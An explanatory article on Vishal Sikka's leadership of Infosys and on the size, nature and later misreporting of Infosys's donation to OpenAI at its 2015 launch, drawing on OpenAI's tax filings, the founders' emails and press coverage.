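# Vishal Sikka, Infosys and the funding pledge behind OpenAI's 2015 launch

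## Vishal Sikka and Infosys before the donation

Vishal Sikka is an Indian-born American computer scientist and businessman who ran Infosys, one of India's largest IT services companies, from August 2014 to August 2017. He had previously led product development at SAP, the German business software company, and he founded an AI company, Vianai Systems, in 2019. When OpenAI, the research laboratory that later built ChatGPT, launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, its founders listed Infosys among donors who had together committed $1 billion, and Sikka as an adviser.

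Many retellings of that promise confuse a pledge, a donation and an equity stake. A pledge, or commitment, is a public statement that money will follow. It does not show that any money was given, since the donor may pay late, pay part of the sum or pay nothing. A donation is money or goods that a nonprofit receives, and the giver gets no ownership or share of profit in return. An equity stake is part ownership of a company. Its value rises and falls with the company's, and the holder can usually sell it.

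At its launch, OpenAI was a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a charity exempt from US income tax. Such an organisation has no shareholders, so it has no shares to give donors. It files yearly accounts on Form 990, which anyone may read, though the public copy usually omits donors' names. In February 2026, Sikka said, "It was a donation because OpenAI was a pure nonprofit at the time," according to Business Today's *What did he see?* (2026).

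### What Infosys sold in 2014

Infosys builds, runs and maintains other companies' software. It took in $8.25 billion and made a net profit of $1.75 billion in the year to March 2014, according to its *Form 20-F* (2014), the annual report that foreign companies file with the US securities regulator. The company had 160,405 employees, up from 104,850 five years earlier, and $4.3 billion in cash. About 61% of revenue came from North America, and banks and insurers were the largest group of customers.

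Those customers mostly bought people's time. Infosys' *Fact Sheet* (2014) for the same year attributes 59.2% of revenue, excluding products, to "time and materials" work and 40.8% to fixed-price work. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays a rate for each person for as long as the job lasts, while under a fixed-price contract the client pays an agreed sum and Infosys bears the risk that the job takes longer than planned. Software products and platforms, which a company can sell again without hiring more people, brought in about 5% of revenue.

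Infosys managers therefore closely watched revenue per billed person-month and utilisation, the share of the IT staff's time that Infosys could bill to clients. Revenue per billed person-month, excluding the back-office business, fell by 3% in the year to March 2013 as clients pressed for lower prices. Utilisation, including trainees, was 66.9% in the year to March 2012, down from 70.3% the year before. Salaries are largely fixed in advance, so idle engineers directly reduce profit.

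Automation threatens a business like this because customers pay for labour. Suppose a client hires ten engineers for a year, or 120 billed person-months, and a new tool then does the work of three of them. The bill falls to 84 person-months, and Infosys is left paying three engineers it can't bill for. Under a fixed-price contract, Infosys keeps the saving, but probably not for long, because most of its clients could leave on 90 days' notice or less and a rival with the same tool could offer a lower price.

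In a 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, Sikka said that Infosys had begun by developing and maintaining applications, which he called "a very human, cognitive job". He said the industry's fast growth over the previous twenty years had come from more mechanical work: looking after clients' computer infrastructure, running their back-office processes and testing software. He thought automation could take over huge parts of this mechanical work.

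Sikka was looking back, though, and the worries people voiced in 2014 were somewhat different. *The burden of legacy*, a long feature in the Indian magazine Open, published between his appointment and his first day in charge, has a good deal about ready-made software, cloud computing and mobile phones but nothing about AI. In it Sharad Sharma, co-founder of a lobby group for Indian software product firms, argued that Infosys was the first to suffer from a change that would reach all its rivals, because customised work alone would soon stop being profitable. T. V. Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, disagreed. He said that somebody had to service the trillions of dollars' worth of software installed around the world, and that the real trouble was a fight for market share in a stagnant market.

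The figures for that year fit Pai's view better, since Infosys's larger rival Tata Consultancy Services was selling much the same services and growing faster. Open reported revenue growth of 24.2% for Infosys and 29.9% for Tata. The Infosys figure is in rupees, and the rupee had fallen sharply; in dollars, Infosys grew by 11.5%. Between the years to March 2012 and March 2014, its revenue rose by 18% but its net profit by only 2%, and its operating profit fell slightly. In *Moving Up the Labor Value Chain*, an interview with Sikka for the technology news site The Information, Nellis attributed the flat profits to big companies outsourcing less now that they had cloud software and easy-to-use devices.

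Infosys had anticipated some of this. Under a strategy called Infosys 3.0, it planned to earn a third of its revenue from new technologies over time, according to its 2013–14 annual report, and it had set up separate units for them. Open judged the plan a failure. The share of staff who quit also rose, from 16.3% in the year to March 2013 to 18.7% the following year.

### The founders and their company

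Seven engineers led by N. R. Narayana Murthy founded Infosys in 1981 with money that, by Open's account, he had borrowed from his wife Sudha. Only founders served as chief executive for the next 33 years: Murthy for 21 years, Nandan Nilekani for five, S. Gopalakrishnan for four and S. D. Shibulal for three. Pai, who lost out to Shibulal in 2011 because of this custom, told Open that the policy "was a mistake and has hurt the company". He had a personal stake in the matter, but Open found that other senior employees had resented the policy too.

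In India, founders who remain shareholders are legally called promoters, a category that also includes their families' holdings. The Companies Act of 2013 defines a promoter as anyone a company names as one in its prospectus or annual return, anyone who controls its affairs, or anyone whose directions its board is used to following. At Infosys, the founders' power rested more on influence than on shares. Their holding had shrunk steadily since the company listed in 1993, and by 2014 it was far too small to outvote the other shareholders (in 2024 it was 14.6%). Their influence came from the chief executive's office, their seats on the board, and Murthy's standing.

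Murthy still had enough standing in 2013 that, when Infosys fell behind its competitors, the board asked him back as executive chairman at the age of 66. He had long argued that executives over sixty should make way for younger people, and had retired himself. He brought his son Rohan with him as executive assistant. Over the following year thirteen senior executives left. Some in the company attributed this to the difficulty of working with Rohan, while an industry executive told Open that Murthy might have deliberately cleared them out so that a new chief could choose his own team. Those who left made no public complaint, which fits either explanation.

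An unnamed former executive told Open that Murthy hardly listened to anyone and that only Nilekani had argued with him successfully. Others credited Murthy with ending the founders' era himself, though later than he should have.

The board then went outside the company and appointed Sikka. A Firstpost commentator compared Infosys to a family business that had run out of relatives, and thought the decision must have been simpler with no promoter left to consider. As part of the change, Murthy and Gopalakrishnan gave up their executive posts on 14 June 2014 and were to stay on the board as non-executives only until 10 October. Shibulal was to leave the board on 31 July. Murthy would then become chairman emeritus, an honorary title, according to Business Insider India's *Infosys Appoints Vishal Sikka As CEO And MD, Murthy As Chairman Emeritus* (2014). The founders kept their shares and were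 still promoters when some of them fell out with the board during Sikka's tenure.

### Sikka's training in AI

Sikka was born in 1967 and grew up in Gujarat, in western India. He studied at the Maharaja Sayajirao University in Vadodara, then moved to Syracuse University in New York State, where he took a degree in computer science. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 1996 with a thesis called *Integrating Specialized Procedures into Proof Systems*. His adviser was Michael Genesereth, a specialist in logic and AI. Stanford's list of Genesereth's students and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vishal Inder Sikka* entry both give this year, title and adviser.

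The thesis belongs to the older, logical branch of AI. A proof system is a program that starts from statements in a formal language and derives new ones by fixed rules. Because it is general, it is often slow. To determine whether 7 is less than 12, it may have to work through the axioms of arithmetic, while a calculator would give the answer at once. Programmers had long added special-purpose routines, like those in a calculator, to proof systems, but they usually had to build each one into the system.

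Two years before he graduated, Sikka (1994) published a summary, *Integrating Specialized Procedures in Proof Systems*, that proposed a formalism called C-FOL. The user describes a specialized procedure to the proof system in an extended version of the system's own language, and the system can then work out when to call it. Sikka showed that C-FOL could do the same reasoning as two well-known AI systems of the day. He also gave results on soundness (the system proves only what follows) and completeness (it can prove everything that follows).

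None of this is close to neural networks, the programs that learn from large numbers of examples and on which OpenAI later built its reputation. But Sikka told Knowledge at Wharton that as a student he had spent a summer at Intel applying neural networks to chip manufacturing. The interview transcript gives his doctoral field as "Turing-proving", which must be a mishearing of "theorem proving".

Profiles of Sikka often link him to Marvin Minsky of MIT and John McCarthy of Stanford, whom he calls the fathers of AI. The links are plausible, but the details come from Sikka. He told Menon (2023) in an interview for the American Bazaar that he wrote to Minsky from India while still at school and got a letter back, and that he later took Minsky's classes at MIT while he was a student at Syracuse. He told Knowledge at Wharton that Minsky wrote the recommendation for his admission to Stanford, that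 McCarthy was "one of my teachers" there, and that McCarthy gave a seminar on how to state a problem. Neither man supervised his doctorate. McCarthy died in 2011 and Minsky in 2016, so neither could confirm or correct these accounts.

His other academic connections are easier to check. Sikka told Menon that Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and a prominent writer on AI risk, was his "academic sibling", meaning that they had the same doctoral adviser. Stanford's list confirms this and puts Russell ten years ahead of him. John Etchemendy, a Stanford philosopher and logician, joined the Infosys board in December 2014. In the company's announcement, Infosys (2014), Sikka called him "an extraordinary teacher to me and countless other students".

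When Sikka began his doctorate at Stanford, he asked his adviser what to work on. The adviser said he had no idea, and told Sikka to find a problem himself and let the faculty judge whether it was good enough. This shocked Sikka, who by his own account had grown up learning to follow orders. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the lesson shaped much of his effort to change Infosys, which was used to doing what clients told it.

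### SAP, and the move to Infosys

After Stanford and a short spell at Xerox's research labs, Sikka started two software companies, iBrain and Bodha.com, and sold both. He joined SAP in 2002, became its first chief technology officer in 2007 and joined its executive board in 2010. SAP sells standard software that large companies use for accounting, inventory and payroll. He is best known there for HANA, a database that keeps its data in memory instead of on disk, which makes querying large amounts of data much faster. By the time he left, he was responsible for all of SAP's products, according to Infosys's announcement of his appointment (2014).

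Sikka came to Infosys from SAP, a software company that could sell the same program to new customers without adding an engineer for each sale. Infosys had very little business of that kind. A JP Morgan analyst quoted in Open thought Sikka's background was a good fit because IT services were becoming more like software. A former Infosys executive expected a culture shock.

Sikka resigned from SAP in early May 2014, and his name had circulated as a candidate for Infosys CEO ever since, as Rediff's *Vishal Sikka is new Infosys CEO* (2014) noted. On his blog, he angrily dismissed talk that he had left because SAP had passed him over for promotion. Infosys announced his appointment on 12 June. K. V. Kamath, the independent director who led the search, said outside recruitment firms had helped. Murthy praised Sikka's record and "value system" and called him an ideal choice.

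Sikka joined the board on 14 June 2014 as chief executive-designate and took over from Shibulal on 1 August. Business Today wrote in 2026 that he had joined as an executive vice president, but the company's announcement contradicts this. Sikka continued to live in Palo Alto, California. U. B. Pravin Rao, an Infosys president, became chief operating officer.

Sikka later said he found a nervous workforce and depressing survey results. Clients gave Infosys high marks for quality and professionalism, but their lowest marks for innovation, unprompted suggestions and importance to their strategy. A client and friend of Sikka's, the chief operating officer of a large mining company, said he had been telling Infosys for some time that its people did what he asked very well but did not bring him ideas.

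## December 2015: OpenAI's launch and the promise of support from Infosys

OpenAI launched on Friday, 11 December 2015, sixteen months after Sikka took charge of Infosys. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, signed the launch post. The post described OpenAI as a nonprofit research company that wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole (OpenAI, 2015). Brockman came from the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever from Google. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

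### The text of the announcement

Brockman and Sutskever named six people and three organizations that "are donating to support OpenAI". The people were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The organizations were Infosys, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business) and YC Research (Y Combinator's research arm). "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion," Brockman and Sutskever wrote, adding that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

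They did not say how much Infosys or any other single donor had pledged, when the donors would pay, or whether the commitments were legally binding. Some of the $1 billion may have been meant as goods or services instead of cash, since Amazon Web Services sells computing time. There is no reason to think the donors promised equal sums, which would have been about $111 million each, since they included both a startup founder and Amazon.

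The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology, republished OpenAI's press release on the day of the launch. In that copy, which Conn (2015) posted as *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wants AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from OpenAI's own page today. An Indian news agency quoted the longer phrase on 12 December, so OpenAI probably edited the page later. The two sentences on the donors are the same in both versions.

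### Where the $1 billion came from

Musk proposed the $1 billion figure. After he sued OpenAI in 2024, the company published some of the founders' emails. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman had at first planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015, nineteen days before the launch, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Musk replied that evening that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google or Facebook was spending. He suggested saying that OpenAI was "starting with a $1B funding commitment" and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. The full exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation.

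OpenAI was trying to win a lawsuit when it published this, and the body of its post left out a short sentence from the middle of the quotation, "This is real." Fortune (2024) included it. The rest of the quotation seems to be advice on publicity, but in the omitted sentence Musk also offers a guarantee, though in an email and not in a contract.

Infosys's share can't be worked out from the total because of Musk's guarantee. If the other eight donors had promised a combined $200 million, Musk would have owed $800 million. If they had promised $50 million, he would have owed $950 million, and the announcement would have read the same. The emails don't show Infosys's share either. They don't mention Infosys or Sikka by name, though some names are blacked out.

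Musk chose the number with researchers in mind. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he emailed Altman three days before the launch. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was preparing very large counteroffers for everyone joining OpenAI. Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI* that the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who hadn't seen these emails, guessed at the time that the announcement might be a recruiting advertisement.

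The $1 billion figure was also fairly safe to announce, because OpenAI could not have spent the money quickly. In February 2016 Brockman put the founding team's salaries at $275,000 each a year. At that rate the nine founding staff named in the announcement would have cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.25 per cent of the pledge. By July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff, and Sutskever wanted to enlarge its main computing cluster more than eightfold, which he thought would cost at most $18 million over the next year. Donors could therefore promise large sums without expecting to be asked for most of the money soon, and outsiders could not easily tell if a promise went unpaid. By March 2024, OpenAI said, the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Sikka has put Infosys's part at about $3 million.

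### Sikka's account

Sikka explained the decision in a blog post dated Palo Alto, 12 December. Infosys seems to have published it on Monday 14 December, the date given in *OpenAI is opportunity to do something about AI*, an agency report in Business Standard. The company's version was probably a little longer than the one on Sikka's own blog, since newspapers quoted phrases from it that do not appear in his.

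Sikka began with Marvin Minsky, whose teaching and advice, he wrote, had led him to focus on AI in his graduate studies. A few weeks earlier Minsky had complained about the lack of fundamental progress in AI, and Sikka wrote that he felt sad listening to him. He saw OpenAI as a chance to "do something about it". He hoped its researchers would work on the most important problems for as long as they took, and not stop at "identifying dancing cats in videos". In February 2026 he gave a different explanation to an audience in India. He said that neural networks had already made the direction of AI clear by 2015, citing the image-recognition program AlexNet, and that "we had to have an AI platform that we could use", Business Today reported. He had not written about a platform for Infosys to use in 2015.

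According to Sikka, the approach grew out of conversations with Altman, who was thinking about an "open ecosystem" for AI and other things. Sikka and Alan Kay, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, shared their ideas and experience with him. Sikka called Kay "my friend and teacher", and the two appeared together in a conversation about innovation that Goldman Sachs published while Sikka ran Infosys. Kay evidently knew Altman and thought highly of him, having once called him a "builder of civilizations". Sikka did not write that Kay had introduced them, or say who had first raised the subject of money.

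Altman then asked whether Sikka would mind that the new body would be "untethered" and would produce results for humanity in general, meaning that Infosys would have no say over the research and no special claim on its results. Sikka wrote that Altman was "somewhat surprised" when he replied that he would support the venture only if this openness was a fundamental requirement. He had seen company research teams struggle constantly to show that their work was immediately relevant to the business, and he thought this pressure defeated the point of research.

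Another reason he gave for opening AI to everyone was that people trust complex systems, such as nuclear reactors, lathes and lorries, when they understand them and can predict what they will do. If AI stayed in the hands of a few specialists, he argued, everyone else would end up "praying to and mythifying" it. Nuclear reactors were an odd example, since governments decide who may build them, however well engineers understand them.

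Sikka expected Infosys to benefit as AI changed both the software its more than 150,000 engineers built and the way they worked. He thought the company could automate much of its mechanical work, and staff could then learn to build intelligent systems themselves. He also grouped OpenAI with the good causes that Infosys and its founders already supported, such as an award for young computer scientists, a foundation for the pure sciences, and computer science teaching in the United States.

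Sikka mentioned no shares, licence or early access in return for the money. If OpenAI published everything, Tata Consultancy Services and other rivals could read it on the same day. Any advantage for Infosys would have had to come from using the research better than they did, or from knowing the people involved.

### How open OpenAI meant to be

OpenAI promised less openness than Sikka had asked for. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that OpenAI would share any patents, which allowed it to withhold some work. Altman had already told Musk on 20 November that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Whether he mentioned this to Sikka is unknown.

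The founders went further in private three weeks after Sikka wrote his post. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone who warned that open AI could be dangerous and linked to an essay on the subject. Sutskever summarized the essay's argument for the others, which was that if AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind.

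Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such a system. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right for the time being, because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

Sikka had been thinking about whether the public would trust AI, and Sutskever about who might misuse it, so neither man's argument refutes the other's. But Sikka had made openness a condition of his support, while Sutskever treated it as a policy that OpenAI would later drop. Brockman took a similar position to Sutskever's in March 2016, in draft answers for a fact checker at Wired magazine, where he said that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later.

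### Sikka as an adviser

OpenAI's announcement named five advisers: Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio, Kay, Sergey Levine and Sikka. Bengio was one of the leading researchers on neural networks, and Abbeel and Levine worked on robot learning. Sikka, who had a doctorate in AI, was the only one of the five who headed a company on the list of donors.

Brockman and Sutskever wrote only that the five "are advisors to the group", without describing their duties, meetings, pay or length of service. The role was not a seat on the board, which Altman had planned in November to fill with himself, Musk and Sutskever, followed by two outsiders. Sikka did not say in his post what he would do as an advisor.

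The only advice Sikka is known to have given came before the launch, when he and Kay talked to Altman. The published emails continue for years after that but contain no mention of the five advisers meeting. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that Altman and Brockman had asked her to join their "informal advisory board". Its only member at the time was Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve. The 2015 group had either lapsed by then or never counted as a board.

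The emails are weak evidence that Sikka did nothing, because they were selected for a lawsuit and for OpenAI's defence, they are mostly between the founders, and advice is often given by phone or in person. Still, there is little sign that his role amounted to much. Business Today's *Only if Narayan Murthy, Vishal Sikka were on same page* (2025) says Sikka backed an investment and then "went on to serve as an adviser". That order is wrong, since OpenAI named him an adviser in the same post that named Infosys a donor.

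### How the press reported the pledge

Press reports misdescribed the pledge from the first day. Fortune (2015) correctly listed Infosys among the corporate backers, but wrote of "the $1 billion donated", as if OpenAI already had the money. On 12 December, Business Standard carried a report from the Indian agency IANS, *Elon Musk, Infosys, others back OpenAI with $1 bn*, which put Infosys first among the companies "committing $1 billion" but called the sum a donation in its last line. NDTV later wrote that OpenAI had "received" a $1 billion donation from a group that included Infosys. All three reports made clear that the money came from several donors.

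A subheading in Business Standard, an Indian financial daily, made it look as if Sikka or Infosys had promised the whole $1 billion. *Artificial intelligence is for all*, published early on 15 December Indian time, carried the subheading "Commits $1 billion for OpenAI" under a headline that ended with Sikka's name. The article itself was accurate. It listed other donors and quoted OpenAI's sentence about what "these funders" had committed in total. The news site Rediff reprinted the article that morning as *Artificial intelligence is the backbone of change, says Sikka* (2015), without the subheading.

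The claim that Infosys alone had committed $1 billion was implausible, because that was more than half of its net profit for the year to March 2014, though Business Standard's subeditor may only have been short of space. Other coverage avoided the mistake. Electronic Design's *Technologists commit $1 billion to nonprofit OpenAI* (2015), published a day before the Business Standard article, attributed the commitment to a group that included Infosys. Higginbotham, writing on 16 December, credited it to Musk and "fellow tech kingpins" and did not mention Infosys.

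Later press reports described the pledge as an investment. In 2025 Business Today wrote that Sikka had "reportedly" approved putting $1 billion into OpenAI. In February 2026 The Tribune reported Sikka's statement that the money had been a donation, but described an Infosys proposal to invest up to $1 billion that the company later withdrew. In December 2015 OpenAI had written of donors and Sikka had written of "supporting" the venture. Neither had mentioned an investment or given a figure for Infosys.

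## What Infosys paid, and whether it could have owned a share of OpenAI

Sikka mentioned the size of Infosys's donation in passing in February 2026. "We gave them $3 million or something like that," he told an audience at the India Today AI Summit, according to Business Today. No other figure from anyone involved is known. Infosys has confirmed that it gave something, and OpenAI's tax filings put an upper limit on the gift, so $3 million is believable but not proven.

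### What OpenAI's nonprofit received

The charity's tax filings are the strongest evidence about the money, because an officer signs them under penalty of perjury. *Openai Inc*, an entry in ProPublica's database of US nonprofits, gives the main figures for each year since 2016.

| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
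| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million |

The contributions for these six years total $133,175,516, about 13% of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced. Another $5 million came in between 2022 and 2024, nearly all of it in 2023. The totals are consistent with what OpenAI said in March 2024 about the money it had received from Musk and its other donors.

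From 2016 to 2018, while the nonprofit was still paying for the research itself, donors gave it roughly what it needed. It received $96.9 million and spent $91.5 million. Brockman and Sutskever had said at the launch that they expected to spend very little of the $1 billion in the first few years, so the unpaid 87% does not mean that the donors broke their word. By early 2017, according to OpenAI, the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. At that rate, the full amount pledged would have lasted less than a year.

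The public copies of these filings omit donors' names, so nobody can look up Infosys in them. The totals may also understate the help OpenAI received, because US charities do not count donated services as contributions on Form 990. Free computing time from Amazon, or engineers on loan from Infosys, would probably not be included. Sikka's statement that "we gave them $3 million" suggests that Infosys gave cash.

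Siviq, a website that reproduces data from charity filings, lists one non-cash contribution to OpenAI for 2016, worth $3,784,637. The amount is close to his figure, but OpenAI valued the contribution as a loan balance, so it was probably a debt that a lender had agreed to forgive. The lender may have been Altman, who had lent OpenAI $10 million by the time it applied for charitable status, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Nothing suggests that Infosys ever lent OpenAI money.

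Subtracting the loan from the year's contributions leaves $10,000,000, which must be what OpenAI received in cash. If Infosys paid its $3 million in 2016, the money made up 30% of that cash and could have covered more than a quarter of the year's spending. The donation was small compared with the announced $1 billion, but it could have mattered a lot to OpenAI in its first year.

When Infosys paid is less clear. In a report that The Tribune carried, Sikka told the Indian news agency ANI that the company gave the donation "back in 2015". He was probably remembering the promise, not the payment. OpenAI's nonprofit had net assets of $2,569,398 at the end of 2016, exactly its surplus for that year, so it must have started the year with no net assets. A gift of $3 million in the last three weeks of 2015 would have shown up in the accounts, unless OpenAI spent it at once or another organisation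 was holding it.

### How far to trust the $3 million

In May 2023 Infosys confirmed to the technology news site TechCrunch that it had made a donation, but did not say how much. The confirmation came from the company itself, almost six years after Sikka left, when Infosys had no need to protect his reputation. It rules out the possibility that Infosys promised money and then paid nothing.

Sikka had mentioned OpenAI to shareholders much earlier, in the letter that opens Infosys' *Annual Report 2015-16* (2016). He thought AI would not eliminate jobs, and argued that technology should amplify what people can do. He wrote that this was why "we participate in OpenAI and other initiatives to develop and advance AI openly". He gave no amount and had little reason to, since Infosys made a net profit of $2.05 billion that year and $3 million was about half a day's profit.

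The amount therefore rests on Sikka's memory, and he got several dates and timings wrong in the same remarks. He said the donation was 11 years ago, but it was a little over ten. He said he had just started at Infosys at the time, but he had been running it for sixteen months. He also said that AlexNet, the image-recognition program, was two years old by then, although it had won the ImageNet contest three years earlier, in 2012. These statements would all be roughly right if Infosys had backed OpenAI around the end of 2014, so Sikka seems to remember the donation as happening in his first months in the job.

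He was also wrong that AlexNet had beaten humans. It included the right label among its five guesses for about 85% of the test pictures, while a practised person could do so for about 95%. Other neural networks reached the human level early in 2015, so his broader point, that the direction of AI was visible by the time OpenAI launched, is still reasonable.

Sikka could have remembered roughly how much money he approved even if he muddled the dates. But he added "or something like that" to the figure, and donors to OpenAI have misremembered larger sums. Musk wrote on Twitter in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million, then said in court three years later that it was $38 million. Sikka may also have had a reason to prefer a low number. Journalists were asking him that week about a fortune Infosys had supposedly missed, and a smaller gift would make the loss look smaller.

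Infosys's donation was a small part of the $1 billion OpenAI announced, even allowing for a plausible error in Sikka's memory. If Infosys gave $3 million, that was 0.3% of the announced total and about 2% of what OpenAI's nonprofit had received by the end of 2021. If Sikka's figure is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, Infosys gave between $1 million and $9 million, which is still less than 1% of the announced total and at most 7% of the money received.

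### What other donors gave

Musk gave far more than Infosys but fell much further short of what he had offered. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes his irritation on the witness stand in April 2026, when William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether he had backed away from his commitment. Musk conceded that he had said he would commit up to a billion dollars, according to techyes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a repost of The Verge's coverage of the trial. He said he had lost faith in the mission, and argued that he had also contributed his reputation and OpenAI's name. When the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told him to answer the question, he said, "In monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

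That is 29% of what the nonprofit received through 2021, about thirteen times Sikka's figure for Infosys, and less than 4% of $1 billion. Taken literally, his private offer to make up any shortfall would have left him owing OpenAI another $867 million.

OpenAI says Musk withheld funding in late 2017, during talks about a for-profit company in which he wanted majority ownership and to be chief executive. Reid Hoffman, another of the original donors, paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. OpenAI published this account while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit.

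YC Research's contribution is harder to assess. TechCrunch reported in its 2023 analysis that YC Research, one of the three organisations on the 2015 list, had given nothing. But Cause IQ, a database of US nonprofits, lists a 2017 grant to OpenAI of $16,028,500 from YC Org, whose name also suggests a link to Y Combinator. That was nearly half of OpenAI's contributions for the year. Both findings could be right if YC Org is a separate legal body, or if it was passing on money from someone else, since a record of a grant between charities does not show the original source of the money.

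One of the largest gifts came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that was not on the list. It announced in 2017 that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years, ten times Sikka's figure for Infosys. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and the tax filings list him as a director from that year. A large donor could evidently negotiate a say in how OpenAI was run. Sikka, by contrast, had wanted the laboratory to have no obligation to the companies that funded it.

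Nobody has published how much Infosys promised, so it is impossible to tell from this evidence whether it kept its promise. If it pledged $3 million, it paid in full, unlike Musk, who did not pay all of his pledge. If it pledged $30 million, it paid a tenth.

### The supposed $1 billion investment

The best-known claim about Infosys and OpenAI is that Infosys nearly bought a large stake. In the report The Tribune carried in February 2026, ANI also wrote that Infosys had proposed putting as much as $1 billion into the laboratory around the time of its launch and later dropped the idea. ANI cited no person or document for this, and it did not say who had withdrawn the proposal or when.

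The claim was already circulating in September 2025, when Business Today reported a LinkedIn post by Meenal Goel, a chartered accountant and wealth adviser. She blamed a clash between Murthy and Sikka for Infosys walking away from a $1 billion investment that she thought could now be worth $45 billion. *Infosys’ Biggest GenAI Regret Ever*, an article on the Indian technology news site AIM, calls the money a $1 billion donation by Infosys in its summary and an investment in the line below its headline. But its opening sentence lists Infosys alongside Musk, Amazon Web Services, YC Research and others.

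The documents from 2015 and 2016 contain no sign of such a proposal. In his letter in the annual report, Sikka told shareholders that Infosys had made several investments and three acquisitions during the year, and that it would keep investing in innovative companies. He did not mention OpenAI in that passage, though he had a few pages earlier, in his argument about jobs and openness.

A $1 billion stake in OpenAI would also have been twice the size of Infosys's $500 million innovation fund, which it used to buy stakes in young companies. That year it invested in six of them, working on things like air quality monitoring, wearable technology and 3-D imaging.

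Critics are right that Infosys had the money to put $1 billion into OpenAI. It held $5.2 billion in liquid assets in March 2016, and Business Today noted that it later turned back to buybacks and other shareholder returns. But $1 billion was nearly half of a year's net profit. Infosys's shares trade in India and the United States, so if its board had considered putting that much into a month-old laboratory and then changed its mind, there would probably be some record of the decision.

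The larger problem is that OpenAI did not create a company that could take investors until March 2019, nineteen months after Sikka left. His dispute with Murthy was real, but it cannot have been the reason Infosys did not buy a share while Sikka was there.

The story that Infosys withdrew an investment probably grew out of the joint pledge. Once someone had attributed the full $1 billion to Infosys and someone else had called it an investment, a withdrawal would explain why Infosys owned nothing. This is a guess, but it relies only on mistakes the press is known to have made, while a real withdrawal would have been a large corporate decision that nobody documented. A board minute or letter from the period could still prove the guess wrong.

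### Why a donor got no shares, and what an investor got

US law lets people deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income because they receive nothing of comparable value in return, and it forbids charities to distribute profits to private owners. If Infosys had received shares for its $3 million, the payment would have been a purchase. There was also no way for an old gift to turn into shares later. When OpenAI became valuable, the gain belonged to the charity and to those who had since invested in its company.

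OpenAI set up that company in 2019 as a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors put money into it, and it employed most of the staff and paid for the research. If it made enough money, investors could receive a return of up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first investors and expected to set it lower for later ones.

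The work moved out of the nonprofit quickly. According to its accounts, its spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. It paid Sutskever $175,000 in 2018 and $29,167 in 2019, when he also received $234,274 from related organisations. Contributions largely stopped soon afterwards, presumably because anyone who wanted to finance OpenAI's research could now hope for a return.

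Hoffman's case shows what the change meant for donors. His charitable foundation had given money to the nonprofit, and he had personally covered OpenAI's payroll when Musk stopped funding it. In 2019 the foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures were among the first investors in the capped-profit company. The foundation's earlier gifts did not count towards its stake, so it had to put in new money. Infosys could hardly have expected better terms for $3 million.

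If Infosys had invested another $3 million in 2019 on the same terms as Hoffman's foundation, the cap would have limited its return to 100 times that, or $300 million. If the stake had grown fiftyfold, Infosys would have been entitled to $150 million and the cap would not have applied. If it had grown two-hundredfold, to $600 million, Infosys could have kept $300 million and the rest would have gone to the nonprofit. Infosys would also have risked losing the whole $3 million. In 2019 OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT and had no obvious way of making $300 million.

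OpenAI has since abolished the cap. In 2025 it decided to replace capped profits with ordinary shares, which it said would help it raise the capital it needed, and on 28 October it announced that the change was complete. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same kind of stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value. When the change was announced, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Our imaginary $3 million stake would also have become ordinary stock, and could now be worth more than $300 million. How much more depends on the rate at which OpenAI exchanged the first investors' capped interests for shares, and on how much the shares were diluted by later fundraising.

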